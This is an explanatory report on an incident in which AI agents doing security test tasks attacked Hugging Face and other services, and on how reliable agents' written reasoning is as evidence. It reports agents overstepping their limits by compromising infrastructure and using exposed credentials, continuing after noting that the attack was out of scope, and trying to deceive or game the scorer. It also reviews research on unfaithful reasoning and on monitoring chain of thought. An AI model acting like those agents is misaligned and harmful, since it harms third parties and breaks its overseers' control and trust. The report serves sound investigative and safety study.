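| finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| getting credentials or shared computing resources | 66 |
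| exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| following an assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| resetting the software under test | 25 |
| helping other agents | 21 |

When the analysis agent chose one main motive for each, it labelled about 60% as aimed at the scorer and 30% as aimed at solutions or earlier attempts. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels closely, and they say the two aims were often hard to separate. An agent might open a record of an earlier attempt to copy its answer, to see how the scorer had marked it, or both.

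This also explains why the agents' actions weren't enough to show why they acted. According to Hugging Face's timeline, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with security tests and their solutions. Someone who saw only this would reasonably conclude that the agents wanted the answers. The false belief about the scorer appeared in the agents' reasoning and messages.

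### Causes that don't depend on the agents' explanations

In OpenAI's tests, no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 are probably impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board. Both results are consistent with agents looking for other routes when they couldn't solve a task in the intended way.

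OpenAI then ran a model through ExploitGym with the software and standing instructions it gives its customers. In preliminary experiments, the rate at which the model tried to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. This is stronger evidence about causes than a correlation, because OpenAI changed the conditions itself. But OpenAI has an interest in showing that its commercial products are safer than its research setup, so independent replication would be valuable.

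These comparisons help explain why attacks were likely under the test conditions. They can't show why a particular agent joined, since many agents with impossible tasks never took part. To learn that, investigators mostly have to rely on what the agent wrote at the time.

One agent wrote in its notes, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." This is good evidence that its reasoning included the limits of its task, especially because it wrote the note during the run and not in reply to an investigator. Other agents noted that the attack was out of scope but continued anyway, giving as reasons that their task was impossible and that their peers were taking part. It's less certain that these reasons led them to continue.

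### Testing whether reasoning mentions a cue

Researchers have tested the reliability of written reasoning with hints. They usually proceed as follows:

1. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. They ask again, but add a cue that points to another answer, such as a line of metadata that gives the answer as C.
3. If the model now answers C, they count the cue as having influenced it.
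4. They check whether the model's reasoning mentions the cue.

The share of influenced answers whose reasoning mentions the cue is a measure of faithfulness:

faithfulness = influenced answers that mention the cue / all influenced answers

The 2025 Anthropic paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* found that when a cue changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. In the other cases, the reasoning often looked like an ordinary argument for the new answer. Developers have long since replaced both models, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current ones.

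*Lie to Me* (2026) uses the same method on a larger scale, with 12 models, 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The model switched to the suggested answer in 10,276 cases, about 29% of the runs with a hint, so such hints change answers often enough to matter, whatever the reasoning shows.

Models can give different answers to the same question, so some of the influences found with this method are just chance. If a model would have switched from B to C without the cue, its reasoning omitted nothing by not mentioning it. A mention doesn't prove influence, because a model can notice a cue and then reach the same answer independently. With thousands of cases, researchers usually need an automated classifier to decide whether the reasoning acknowledges the cue, and the classifier also makes errors.

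The results still matter for an investigation. Even if the reasoning of Ana's agent never mentioned the planted line in her invoice, the line could have affected what the agent did. An investigator would learn more by comparing what the agent does with and without the line.

### When the reasoning has to do some work

A model's written reasoning should be more informative when the model needs it to reach its answer. Emmons and colleagues tested this on Gemini models in 2025. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026), published in October, repeats the experiment on eleven models.

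The experiment compares simple hints, which give the letter of the suggested answer, with complex hints, which give a calculation whose result stands for the letter (0 for A, 1 for B and so on). For example, a complex hint might give the answer as the remainder when 7 × 5 + 4 is divided by 4. The sum is 39, so the remainder is 3, which stands for D.

A model can copy the answer letter from a simple hint while writing about something else. To use a complex hint, it has to do the calculation, and if the calculation is hard enough, it has to write down the intermediate steps. For simple hints, a second model therefore looks for any sign that the reasoning refers to the supplied answer or relies on it. For complex hints, it checks whether the reasoning works through the calculation.

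*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* reports that the original finding holds up well across the larger group of models, not just Gemini. This is probably because a model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces each token. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can read that result and continue from there, so leaving a step out makes the right answer harder to reach.

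### How much weight to give stated reasons

Supporters of using written reasoning as evidence can point to the attack on Hugging Face, which required agents to plan over many steps, share results and react to failures. This would have been difficult without writing. OpenAI found that the agents were very explicit in their reasoning when they planned to deceive the scorer; they also seemed to make little effort to disguise it. Wijk and colleagues note that agents interested in altering the record of their actions didn't seem interested in altering their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it.

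Sceptics would reply that reasoning is just more text from the same model. Nothing in how a model works guarantees that this text lists everything that affected the next action. The simple-hint experiments show that it can omit important influences, and a reader who sees a plausible argument has no obvious reason to suspect an omission. The text can also be hard to interpret. The agents wrote in clipped phrases full of abbreviations, and Wijk and colleagues were sometimes unsure what parts of the excerpts meant.

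The two sides seem to be right about different questions. An agent's reasoning is useful evidence of how it carried out a complicated attack, because the agent probably needed the text to work out the steps. It is weaker evidence of why the agent preferred attacking to stopping, because a preference doesn't have to be worked out step by step. The 97 agents whose reasoning mentioned the scorer were probably looking for information about it. But a general tendency to keep going, which OpenAI had trained into the main model, could also have affected their decision without appearing in the text.

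Ana's payment is closer to the simple hints, because an agent can copy an account number from an invoice without any calculation. The agent might therefore write in its reasoning only that it is paying supplier S as requested.

Conclusions based on what is missing from transcripts need care. The investigators' searches found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person to what other agents were doing, and none of those agents sent an alert. The investigators also found little reasoning about hiding from people, as opposed to automated checks. Both findings depend on a model having searched the transcripts properly and on such thoughts appearing in the text. The finding that no agent sent an alert is firmer, because sending one would have been an action rather than a thought.

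Written reasoning could also become less informative. A more capable model may be able to work through steps internally that an earlier one had to write down. If a developer rewarded reasoning that looked innocent, a model might learn to produce it without changing its behaviour. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI tries not to train its models on their reasoning.

### Evidence from inside the model

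Researchers can also compare a model's stated reason with its internal activity. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a calculation that was too hard for it, along with an answer the user claimed to have found. The model wrote out what looked like ordinary working and arrived at the user's answer. The researchers traced the internal features involved and found that the model had worked backwards from the suggested answer, choosing an intermediate result that would lead to it.

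This goes further than a hint experiment, which can show that a cue changed the answer but not how. But the method studies a simplified copy of the model, and the researchers said it gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Those prompts were also short. Tracing a decision in a transcript of several million tokens would be far harder, and an investigator would first have to find where the agent made it.

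Yu and colleagues found with their probes that a signal inside a model may have little effect on its next action. An investigator who found a signal for "out of scope" in one of OpenAI's agents would therefore still need to test whether it influenced what the agent did. So far, evidence from model internals has been more useful for showing that written reasoning can mislead than for establishing why an agent took a particular action.

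This kind of work also requires the model's weights. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal model that had led the attack, and it told Wijk and colleagues that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it kept the investigators from rerunning an agent without the message board to see whether it would still have attacked. OpenAI kept copies in restricted storage, so somebody could still run such tests later if the company allowed it.

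### When nobody comes forward

For the first few days, Hugging Face didn't know who was operating the agents. Its position would have been much worse if the operator had been a criminal group, which wouldn't have called to ask for stolen credentials to be replaced.

The route of the attack could also have misled investigators. The agents worked from a sandbox they had taken over, which belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal. An investigator who traced the traffic back one step would have reached that customer, who was another victim. To go further, they would have needed records from inside the sandbox, or help from Modal or the operator. Hugging Face obtained some of the records itself and reported the attack to law enforcement, which may be able to demand records that a private company can't.

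Others affected by the incident may have had even less evidence. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI said that its agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident. They used one as a relay and another for storage, and only read data in the other two. The owners of those last two accounts might have seen a login with a valid credential, or noticed nothing. OpenAI said it was notifying the services directly. Without that notice, the owners would probably have had no way to connect the login with an AI agent or OpenAI.
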